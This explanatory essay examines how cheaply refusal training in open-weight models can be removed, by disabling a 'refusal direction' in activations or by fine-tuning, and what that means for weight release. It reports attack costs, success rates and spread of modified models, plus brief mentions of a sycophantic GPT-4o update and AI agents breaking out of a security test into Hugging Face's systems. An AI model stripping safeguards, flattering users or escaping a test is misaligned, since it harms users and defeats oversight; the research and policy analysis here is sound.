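# Cheap activation-level jailbreaking and the case for releasing model weights

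## Open weights, refusal training and how cheaply it can be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and people can use it only through the developer's service. Developers of both kinds train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. In 2024, researchers showed that anyone with the weights of an ordinary open chat model can turn off its refusals for a few dollars and leave its other abilities nearly intact. People were already debating whether developers should release the weights of capable models, and some who argued for release had assumed that the refusals would keep working.

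A model's weights are stored in a computer file that is not especially large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), issued with two open-weight models, reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but copying it takes only as long as downloading the file.

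People often call such models open source. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for most of them because the developers don't release the training code or data. The distinction matters less for the dispute over release, since users can modify a model with the weights alone.

### What a developer controls on its own servers

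Refusal training is only the innermost of several layers of protection around a closed model. Developers commonly add an input filter, which screens requests before the model processes them, and an output filter, which screens answers before the user sees them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes further layers around ChatGPT. Automated systems look for suspicious content and behaviour in single messages and across long conversations, and trained staff review whatever the systems flag. If the staff find a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, may close the person's other accounts, and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible danger to others.

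Companies often use these powers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*. That total covers breaches of any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it doesn't measure dangerous use. The more serious cases go to a team of investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one by a Russian espionage group that had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Monitoring did not stop the group from getting mail records from at least eight organisations, but it let Anthropic see what the group was doing, cut it off, and pass what it had learned to the authorities.

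The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it entirely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

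### What publication takes away

Once the weights are public, all of these outer layers become optional or disappear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and honest businesses may well want them, but any user can trivially disable them. The model runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, so the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers and has no account to ban.

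A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from a single hosting site, and OpenAI could not withdraw those copies as it had withdrawn GPT-4o. OpenAI warned in the model card at release that attackers could get past the refusals and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Hosting sites can still delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person will find another copy. Similarly, a developer that fixes a flaw in an open-weight model can only offer the new version and hope that people switch.

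The losses from releasing weights are closely tied to the attractions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five distinctive properties of open weights: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor use. For example, running a model locally lets a clinic keep patient records on its own premises, where no AI company can see them, but a fraudster would want the same privacy.

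After release, the only safeguards left are those the developer has built into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, rates keeping hazardous text out of the training data among the most durable defences available. The guide also states that safety training "is the only mitigation that continues to apply" after release, which is slightly too strong by its own account, since the effect of filtering the data also stays with the weights. Where a model has learned something dangerous, refusal training is the safeguard meant to keep it from sharing that knowledge with people who ask.

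### What refusal training changes

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of words and word fragments, and in doing so it picks up most of what it will ever know about chemistry, law or programming. In the second, post-training, the developer turns this general predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines certain requests. Refusal training belongs to the second stage. It teaches a model to respond to a dangerous question with an apology, and it leaves the chemistry from the first stage largely where it was. (Removing knowledge that a model has already absorbed is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

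The broader idea behind this picture is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly brings that knowledge to the surface in a suitable form. For some years the idea was too loose to test properly, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "surface". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use a model's weights, which don't count towards its length. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the weights. No one can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built actual programs and treated their lengths as upper limits. They tested three models, with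 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction-following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

The same experiments also partly support the hypothesis's critics, who had objected that on many tasks a model keeps improving through a great deal of later training, which is odd if that training is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining alone made strong performance possible, but that achieving it could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, and that post-training cut the length by several orders of magnitude. So post-training can greatly affect what a model will readily do. The tasks also did not include refusal. These results make it plausible, but do not establish, that refusal training is a thin layer over a large body of knowledge.

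More direct evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which examined Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. Safety training had changed the models' word choices most in the first few words of a reply, where phrases such as "I cannot" occur, and much less after that. Even models without any safety training gave fewer harmful answers when the reply opened with a refusal. Much of the models' apparent caution therefore depended on how a reply began. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on common, innocent data sometimes weakens such refusals unintentionally.

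### The refusal direction

The 2024 finding concerns directions in a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It produces a long list of them for each word or word fragment and revises that list at every layer. In gpt-oss-120b, each list has 2,880 entries and there are 36 layers. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next, activations depend on the text. A direction is a particular pattern across the list, which may be strong, weak or absent at a given moment. Earlier research had linked directions to features such as the sentiment of a passage or the language it is in.

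In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction on which refusal depended in each of 13 open chat models. The models came from five families, had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and had been through one of two styles of safety training. Unaltered, they refused nearly all of a standard set of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers disabled the direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, and one Gemma model would not list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

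An equivalent change to the weights makes the effect permanent. The result is a copy of the model without its refusals, which its owner can share like any other file. Arditi and colleagues estimated that modifying a model with 70 billion weights this way costs less than $5 in computing. Other researchers had already removed refusals by retraining, but that took more work. The $5 doesn't include the skill needed to make the change or the machines needed to run the model afterwards, and those machines are a serious expense for the very largest open-weight models.

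The researchers tested the attack on a second set of 159 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. Three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 7 to 10 percent of the requests before the attack and 78 to 84 percent after it. Three Llama-2 models, after the attack, answered only 4 to 23 percent with their default standing instructions, which include explicit safety guidelines, and 61 to 80 percent without them. Anyone who holds the weights can remove those instructions, so the higher range is the better guide to what publication exposes, although even then the Llama-2 models left 20 to 39 percent of the requests unanswered.

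The models' other abilities barely changed. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics shifted by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suspect that this is because the test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also concede that every measure of coherence they used has flaws. None of these tests measures the quality of answers to harmful requests. The attack success rate measures only whether a model complied, so a confident answer full of mistakes may count as a success.

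Later work has complicated the "single direction" of the title. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 varieties of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, though with a shared core. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for, say, refusals because the model lacks an ability. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises similar results, including a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model with refusal disabled may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. These findings don't overturn the 2024 measurements, but they mean "one direction" is better read as a practical result about 13 models than as a full theory of refusal. Arditi and colleagues themselves warned that it might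 not extend to larger models or to the best closed ones.

The finding has another limit, which matters most for the argument over release. Disabling refusal stops a model from declining requests but adds no knowledge. If a model cannot explain a laboratory procedure correctly, its modified copy will attempt the explanation and get it wrong. The danger from a modified model is therefore limited by what the original model can do. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues thought this danger might be fairly low for the models of the day but could soon become significant as models improved.

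### Which arguments leaned on refusals

Part of the case for publishing weights relies on refusals. A developer tests its finished model, sees it turn down dangerous requests, and concludes that it is safe to publish. That inference fails for any model whose refusals can be removed this cheaply, because the test covers only the unmodified model and users can run a modified one. A more modest argument is that refusals stop people without technical skill. This is harder to dismiss, since most people will never modify a model, but they may not have to. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else to download, so only that team has to spend the $5.

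Much of the rest of the case for releasing weights doesn't depend on refusals. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them, and security teams can run one without depending on a handful of suppliers. Research on the insides of models often needs the weights. Arditi and colleagues, for example, could make their 2024 finding because the weights of 13 models were available to study. The ability to remove refusals cheaply doesn't reduce these benefits, but it changes the size of the harm they may have to outweigh.

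Two further arguments about that harm are that a given model is too weak to be dangerous and that its marginal risk is small, meaning it adds little to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Both can be sound even if the model refuses nothing, but they depend on how capable it is, so an argument that is sound for one release may not be for the next.

Once we assume that a published model will answer any request it can, what is left of each argument for release depends on whether that argument relied on refusal training.

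## The view that little has changed

Arditi and colleagues first announced their finding in an online post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in April 2024. They thought it was safe to publish, writing "We do not believe this introduces any new risks", and gave two reasons. Other researchers had already shown that a little extra training cheaply removes a model's refusals. And for every chat model in the study, the developer had also published the base model, the version that comes out of pretraining before anyone has taught it to refuse. So people who wanted a model that wouldn't refuse had two ways to get one before the activation-level attack existed.

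The claim was a little weaker by June, when the full paper came out. Arditi and colleagues conceded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals, but maintained that it did not substantially alter the risks of publishing weights. This weaker claim is the one worth testing. On this view, open models may still be unsafe, but the 2024 attack gave nobody a new reason to change their mind about publishing weights, because people could already do what it made possible.

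The reason about base models is the weaker of the two. A base model hasn't been trained to be an assistant, and developers don't have to release it alongside the chat model. The evidence on retraining is much stronger.

### What retraining could already do

Most of that evidence dates from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but OpenAI let customers train it further on their own examples. The developer of a closed model can at least detect and undo such an attack, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

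The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to a model with open weights. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model, with 70 billion weights, refused 744 of 783 harmful requests. The retrained one refused 5, a count that a person checked by reading its replies. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense each rose by one point out of 100. The unaltered Llama models were not very robust, since a simple wording trick cut their refusals on another set of requests from nearly all to between 35 and 55 percent.

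Lermen and colleagues withheld their weights, training data and exact method. They wrote that a developer can't recall published weights, so it should test what hostile retraining does to a model before deciding whether to publish. People often credit this lesson to the 2024 finding. Meta had described Llama 2's safety training at length without discussing the threat of hostile retraining.

Retraining then became much cheaper. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, retrained Meta's next model, Llama 3, in July 2024. The version with 70 billion weights took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The version with 8 billion took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, or took half an hour on a free cloud service. Volkov estimated that the processor time needed had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Arditi and colleagues had estimated that their own method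 cost under $5 for a model of the larger size, so within weeks of their paper it was no cheaper than retraining. Their method still had a practical advantage because it needs no collection of harmful answers to train on.

### Where the money goes

A refusal is only one obstacle for someone who wants to do harm with a model. The person also has to run the model and get whatever else the act takes, such as skill, materials and somewhere to work. If R is the money and effort needed to remove refusals, M is the amount needed to run the model and S is the amount needed for everything else, the total is R + M + S.

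Suppose the computing part of R falls from $200, Lermen and colleagues' budget, to $5, Arditi and colleagues' upper limit. The table shows four cases, and all figures other than those two are invented for illustration.

| Case | R, before and after | M | S | Total, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act that needs a laboratory | $200, $5 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $52,200, $52,005 | 0.4% |
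| Abusive messages from a small model on a home computer | $200, $5 | $20 | $30 | $250, $55 | 78% |
| An unskilled person who must first learn how to remove refusals | $700, $80 | $100 | $200 | $1,000, $380 | 62% |
| A hobbyist who modifies 100 models to share | $20,000, $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $22,500, $3,000 | 87% |

In the laboratory case, the attack barely lowers the total cost, and this doesn't depend on the exact figures, which are invented. If the skill and materials cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, the attack would still lower the total by less than 3 percent.

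Abusive messages are different because almost everything except the jailbreak is free. A small model runs on a machine the person already owns, and the text is harmful on its own. The saving is the same $195, but it cuts the total by more than three quarters, from $250 to $55. How much that matters depends on how many people would pay $55 but not $250. There are probably a fair number, mostly at the less serious end.

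For the unskilled person, R includes the value of their time. The table assumes 20 hours of learning before the change and three after it, at $25 an hour. More than two thirds of the saving comes from those shorter hours, and the rest comes from cheaper computing. The hobbyist pays for removal a hundred times, once for each model, so a lower price per model changes how much one person can afford to do.

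A model that answers everything could lower S from $50,000 to, say, $20,000, because it reduces the skill people need. But in 2023 anyone with $200 could already have had the same help from the same model. The possible drop in S is therefore relevant to whether to publish a capable model at all, but not to whether the 2024 attack changed anything.

Prices since then suggest that the cost of removing safeguards deters very few people. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports on Anthropic's September 2026 tests of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, and puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200, six times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2. Yet when Anthropic published its analysis, an American company had already been selling access to a modified GLM-5.3 for about a month.

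### One person modifies, everyone downloads

The best objection to this accounting comes from Tse and colleagues, who point out that only the person who modifies a model pays R, since everyone else can download the modified copy for free. The unskilled person in the table saves the whole $700 this way.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later explained in a comment on the original post why the discoverers had thought it was fine to publish. Anyone who cared enough could already retrain a model, and with open models one such person is enough to supply everyone else. Nanda now writes, "I was wrong on that one", because there turned out to be real demand for the new method. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had the technique's nickname in their titles, and three of those had more than 100,000 downloads. Nanda guesses that the method caught on because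 it was easier and cheaper than retraining and because other people wrote good tools and tutorials for it, which matters a lot to hobbyists with little computing power. Nanda still thinks that modified models would have been available either way and that the method made no big difference.

Arditi seems less settled. In November 2026, Arditi described feeling "a bit torn" to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese account of that article, that Arditi wants a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost every limit removed.

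If the objection is right and one person can supply everyone with a modified model, then an open model's refusals stopped being much of a barrier as soon as one person could remove them, which was in 2023 at the latest. This is a problem for anyone who was relying on refusals, but it also supports the claim that the 2024 attack changed little. Showing that the attack did change something would require evidence that modified models became more numerous, or appeared sooner, because of it.

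Volkov notes that a good modified copy of the larger Llama 3, made by activation-level jailbreaking, was public within 20 days of the model's release. But over the following year, that method did not become the main one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face for models without working safeguards and found 11,598 created up to March 2025. About three quarters were copies of other such models, compressed to fit on smaller machines. Of the rest, 1,620 came from training or retraining and only 548 from the activation-level method.

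The big jump in published models came later. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original modified models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. For the first 22 months, people published about 89 a month. In November 2025 a free tool reduced the whole job to a single command, and over the next four and a half months the rate was about 338 a month. The number of people or groups producing such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. One of them, a real example of the hobbyist in the table, used the new tool to modify 72 different base models in 79 days.

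The computing cost was already a few dollars before November 2025, so price can't explain the jump, but the skill required fell. The evidence is imperfect because developers were also publishing new models to modify during those months, and Garcia and colleagues used a language model to classify the uploads without checking its accuracy against human judgement. Still, it is hard to attribute the near-quadrupling to anything other than the tool, since it began in the month of the tool's release and more than half of the new models were made with it.

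### What the hosting site allows

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is less clear about models that no longer refuse requests, because their makers may not have designed them for any of those purposes. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine".

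Even where the wording is clear, enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up other modified models from the same account, including another version of GLM-5.3, as well as models from other accounts that were advertised for the same purpose. The company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, granted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but considered that different from offering the results to everyone.

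The copying that Garcia and colleagues describe would make stricter enforcement harder. Other users repackage each original modified model 2.4 times on average, and these copies remain when the original is removed. After the study's data collection ended, one prolific repackager's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of that account's 936 files continued to circulate elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their study had spread to five other platforms. But three accounts made 52 percent of all the compressed copies, so a site could make modified models harder to find by acting against a small number of accounts.

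Downloading a stranger's model also carries a risk of malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malware, with 2,428 downloads between them. This is bad for the people affected, but far too rare to deter anyone else.

The download figures give the view that little has changed some of its best support. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each model without safeguards, and 25 models with more than a million each. But ten models account for nearly half of the total. Several of those ten, such as GPT-J and the original Mistral-7B, are models that never had safety training in the first place, so their popularity owes nothing to any attack. Only about 8 percent of the models in the study had more than 10,000 downloads.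 (A download isn't a person, either, since one user or one automated system may fetch the same file many times.)

### How good the copies are

Volkov found that the activation-level method and two kinds of retraining all did minimal damage to performance on multiple-choice exams, which agrees with the small losses that Arditi and colleagues measured. Free copies would matter less if modification damaged a model badly.

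The modified models still refuse more often than their labels suggest. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of the models they found. Those made by the activation-level method answered 68 percent without refusing, compared with 13 percent for the original models. Retraining raised the share from 21 to 78 percent. So a typical download in 2025 still refused about a third of these requests. Two AI judges rated the harmfulness of the modified models' replies above 4 out of 5 on average, but such ratings don't show whether the instructions would work.

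People with more practice get better results. According to Stokel-Walker, the maker of one modified GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests, and Anthropic's researchers, who removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 themselves, found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The request sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but skill seems to affect how complete the removal is as well as who can do it. Anyone who downloads a modified model benefits from its maker's skill for free.

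### Renting a modified model

The largest open-weight models don't run on a home computer, and for them M is the main burden, though commercial services reduce it. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported that a start-up in Palo Alto, California, launched a modified GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, within weeks of the original's release. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) gives the subscription price. In October, as website owners rushed to repair newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites, Wright reported that the company was launching a cheaper version.

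The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026) adds that the company used the activation-level method to remove GLM-5.3's refusals and presents the modified model as suitable for offensive security work and testing other AI systems. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. No US federal policy requires a developer to build particular safeguards into a model, and the voluntary pre-release checks the government introduced in August 2026 exclude open-source models.

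People were selling access to models without safeguards before the September headlines. Garcia and colleagues describe a service that offered several such models, one of them at $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Lin and colleagues mention a role-play site with more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Only the size of the model on offer seems new in 2026.

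A customer pays $20 a month in place of R and M, and doesn't need the skill to set up a very large model. But the customer gives up the privacy of a downloaded copy, because the company can monitor its users much as the developer of a closed model can. That loss of privacy gives someone planning a serious crime good reason to prefer a download, though it may not matter to someone who is merely curious or impatient.

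### Price, skill or distribution

The lower price matters least. It would have fallen from $200 to a few dollars even without the refusal direction, because retraining became just as cheap in the same summer. When the harmful act itself is expensive, the saving is a small part of the total cost. A cost of $1,200 also did not delay a modified GLM-5.3.

Skill matters more, but mainly for the people who produce modified models. The activation-level attack was simple enough to automate completely, and once someone did, the number of producers and the number of modified models both rose sharply. Before then, a model had a modified copy only if someone competent took an interest in it. Famous models would have had one anyway, so the difference is greatest for less famous models, which a hobbyist can now modify by the dozen.

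For the people who use modified models, distribution matters most. Garcia and colleagues tracked software projects built on such models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the single-command tool appeared, and coincided with improvements in a service that lets people install a ready-packaged model with one line of text. Easier installation probably caused the growth, although the only evidence is the timing. A larger supply of modified models did not cause it.

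The discoverers were roughly right about the risk but wrong about the demand. Anyone who assumed in early 2024 that a popular open model would soon circulate without its refusals had no reason to change their mind after the new attack. A developer who expected a model to escape notice, or who thought removing refusals took an expert, did have a reason, and has had a stronger one since November 2025. But the "no new risk" argument only compares one way of removing refusals with another, and doesn't address what a capable model will do without them. Lermen and colleagues had used the same cheap retraining in 2023 to argue for more caution about publishing weights.

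## The view that dangerous models should stay closed

The fullest case for that caution appeared the same autumn. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open-source software had done much more good than harm. But they expected some AI models in the near future to be different, and argued that developers should keep those closed, "at least initially". The argument has changed little since then, although its holders now have more evidence to cite. It runs like this:

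1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Unless the developer filtered the training data, refusal training is the only safeguard that travels with the weights.
3. Anyone can remove it for almost nothing.
4. So publishing a model gives everyone, permanently, whatever the model can do.
5. Some models can do dangerous things that people can't already do by other means.
6. Developers should therefore keep those models closed.

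The ease of removing refusals shows only that they won't hold. Released weights would be impossible to recall even if refusals were unbreakable. A jailbreak also can't show that a capability is dangerous or new, which takes knowledge of biology, software security and what other models can already do. Seger and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably still below the critical level, but called it prudent to assume that the next generation might not be.

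Cheap removal of safeguards also doesn't quite make an unrestricted model available to everyone, since most people can use the largest models only by renting access. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for its open-weight Kimi K3.

### Why irreversibility matters so much

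Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous, and expects to find out by running it on its own servers for a year. Publishing the weights now would bring an extra year of benefits if the model is harmless, but cause lasting harm if it is dangerous. Since the model is nine times as likely to be harmless, waiting is better if the harm would be more than nine times as large as the year's benefits. The possible harm would be much smaller if the developer could withdraw the weights at the first sign of trouble, as it could with some other products.

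Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a published model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. This makes published models hard to fix in a way that most software isn't, since people install ordinary security updates to protect themselves.

The case for waiting holds only if the developer learns something during the year and the weights stay secret. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked within a week. Commey's model includes irreversibility as a one-time loss on top of ordinary misuse. It also allows for one-time losses from closed models, such as a break-in at the provider or a government taking control of it, but the baseline sets those losses at zero, which favors closed models.

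### Why attackers might gain more than defenders

Publishing a dangerous capability might still be worthwhile if it helped defenders more than attackers. Publishing a software flaw often does, because attackers would probably find the flaw anyway, the repair is usually simple and complete, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Shevlane and Dafoe, expected capable AI models to differ on most of these points. Researchers don't understand the models well enough to find the source of many faults, repairs tend to be partial, and some defences require changes to society as well as software. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

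Biology is the clearest example. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites the American Covid-19 vaccine programme as an example of how long defence takes. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where a defender with the same model can find and repair the same flaw.

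### A permanent limit or a temporary one

"At least initially" is compatible with two positions. The stronger is that developers should never publish a model above some threshold of capability. The weaker is that they should hold it back until its safeguards can withstand an attacker who has the weights. Seger and colleagues are closer to the weaker position, since they thought a model might become safe to publish as safety methods improved and society became more resilient.

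The weak form depends on safeguards being cheap to remove. If someone built a safeguard that attackers couldn't remove, people who hold the weak form would have to drop their objection. The strong form assumes that no safeguard will ever be good enough. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 can't establish this because they tested only the refusal training used at the time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes the bolder claim in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Mowshowitz does not object to publishing weaker models, and concedes that models become dangerous at a higher level of capability than expected. Mowshowitz also argues that withholding a few models leaves everyone freer, because if very dangerous models circulate with no working restrictions, governments will try to control the people who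 might use them, which would mean mass surveillance.

Thinking Machines publishes model weights, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) takes a position close to the weak form of this view. The company assumes that release is irreversible and that refusals give no lasting protection. Before releasing its Inkling models, it trained copies to comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. The copies were no more dangerous than open models already available, so it released Inkling. For stronger models, it proposes widening access in steps, and it accepts that some may never reach the last step.

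DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open models have been among the most influential, adopted a policy between the two forms in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns each model to one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests the model without the protections used in its own service.

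| Capability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best existing open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval |
| At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek would judge that margin itself. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee that approves releases in the upper two tiers has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, and calls in outside experts when it sees a need. The policy's status is also unclear, because DeepSeek posted it on the evening of 3 December and it was gone from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that readers had saved.

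### The companies that sell closed models

The best-known warnings of 2026 came from companies whose main business is selling access to closed models. In August, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, wrote in *The Defender's Window* about an incident in July when OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. He says that OpenAI now gives its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies have published models only a few months behind. He wrote that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai was holding back the model's weights for two weeks of safety testing. The article also suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, since an earlier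 open model had done far worse than the best closed ones at building working attacks.

Brockman's post tells companies to repair their systems quickly, preferably with AI. It recommends OpenAI's products, though it says competitors' products would also work. It doesn't ask anyone to stop publishing weights. The incident behind the post involved closed models, and Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what they could do. The incident is therefore evidence that such capabilities are dangerous, but not evidence that keeping weights private is enough to contain them.

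Amodei goes further than Brockman, though not as far as critics had claimed. His statement came out in July, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposes such a ban because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to decide whether open weights add risk. This position matches neither the strong nor the weak form of the view, but a test of what a model can do without its refusals could end up blocking many of the same releases.

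Most of the industry supported open weights that month. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed a letter defending them, with OpenAI among the later signers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain customers if strong open models disappeared. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, repeats a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated one. Commey notes that a company selling closed models keeps its subscription income and users' data whether or not restriction makes anyone safer, so it may favour more restriction than is good for society. Companies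 on the other side have interests too. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and a developer can publish weights to undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

These interests are a good reason to discount what the companies claim about danger, but they don't affect whether anyone can recall a released file. Stronger evidence comes from Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, which both publish weights yet accept that release is hard to undo and that a model's built-in protections may not last. They dispute how often a model is dangerous enough for that to matter. In *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Seger likewise says the vast majority of people agree that the threshold may be reached one day, but argue endlessly over what "one day" means and where the threshold lies.

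### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer accepted the argument and judged its own models honestly, too many dangerous models might still be released. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates how much good the step would do, and some estimates are too high. If one member can act alone, the step is taken whenever the most optimistic member thinks it would do good, even if everyone else disagrees.

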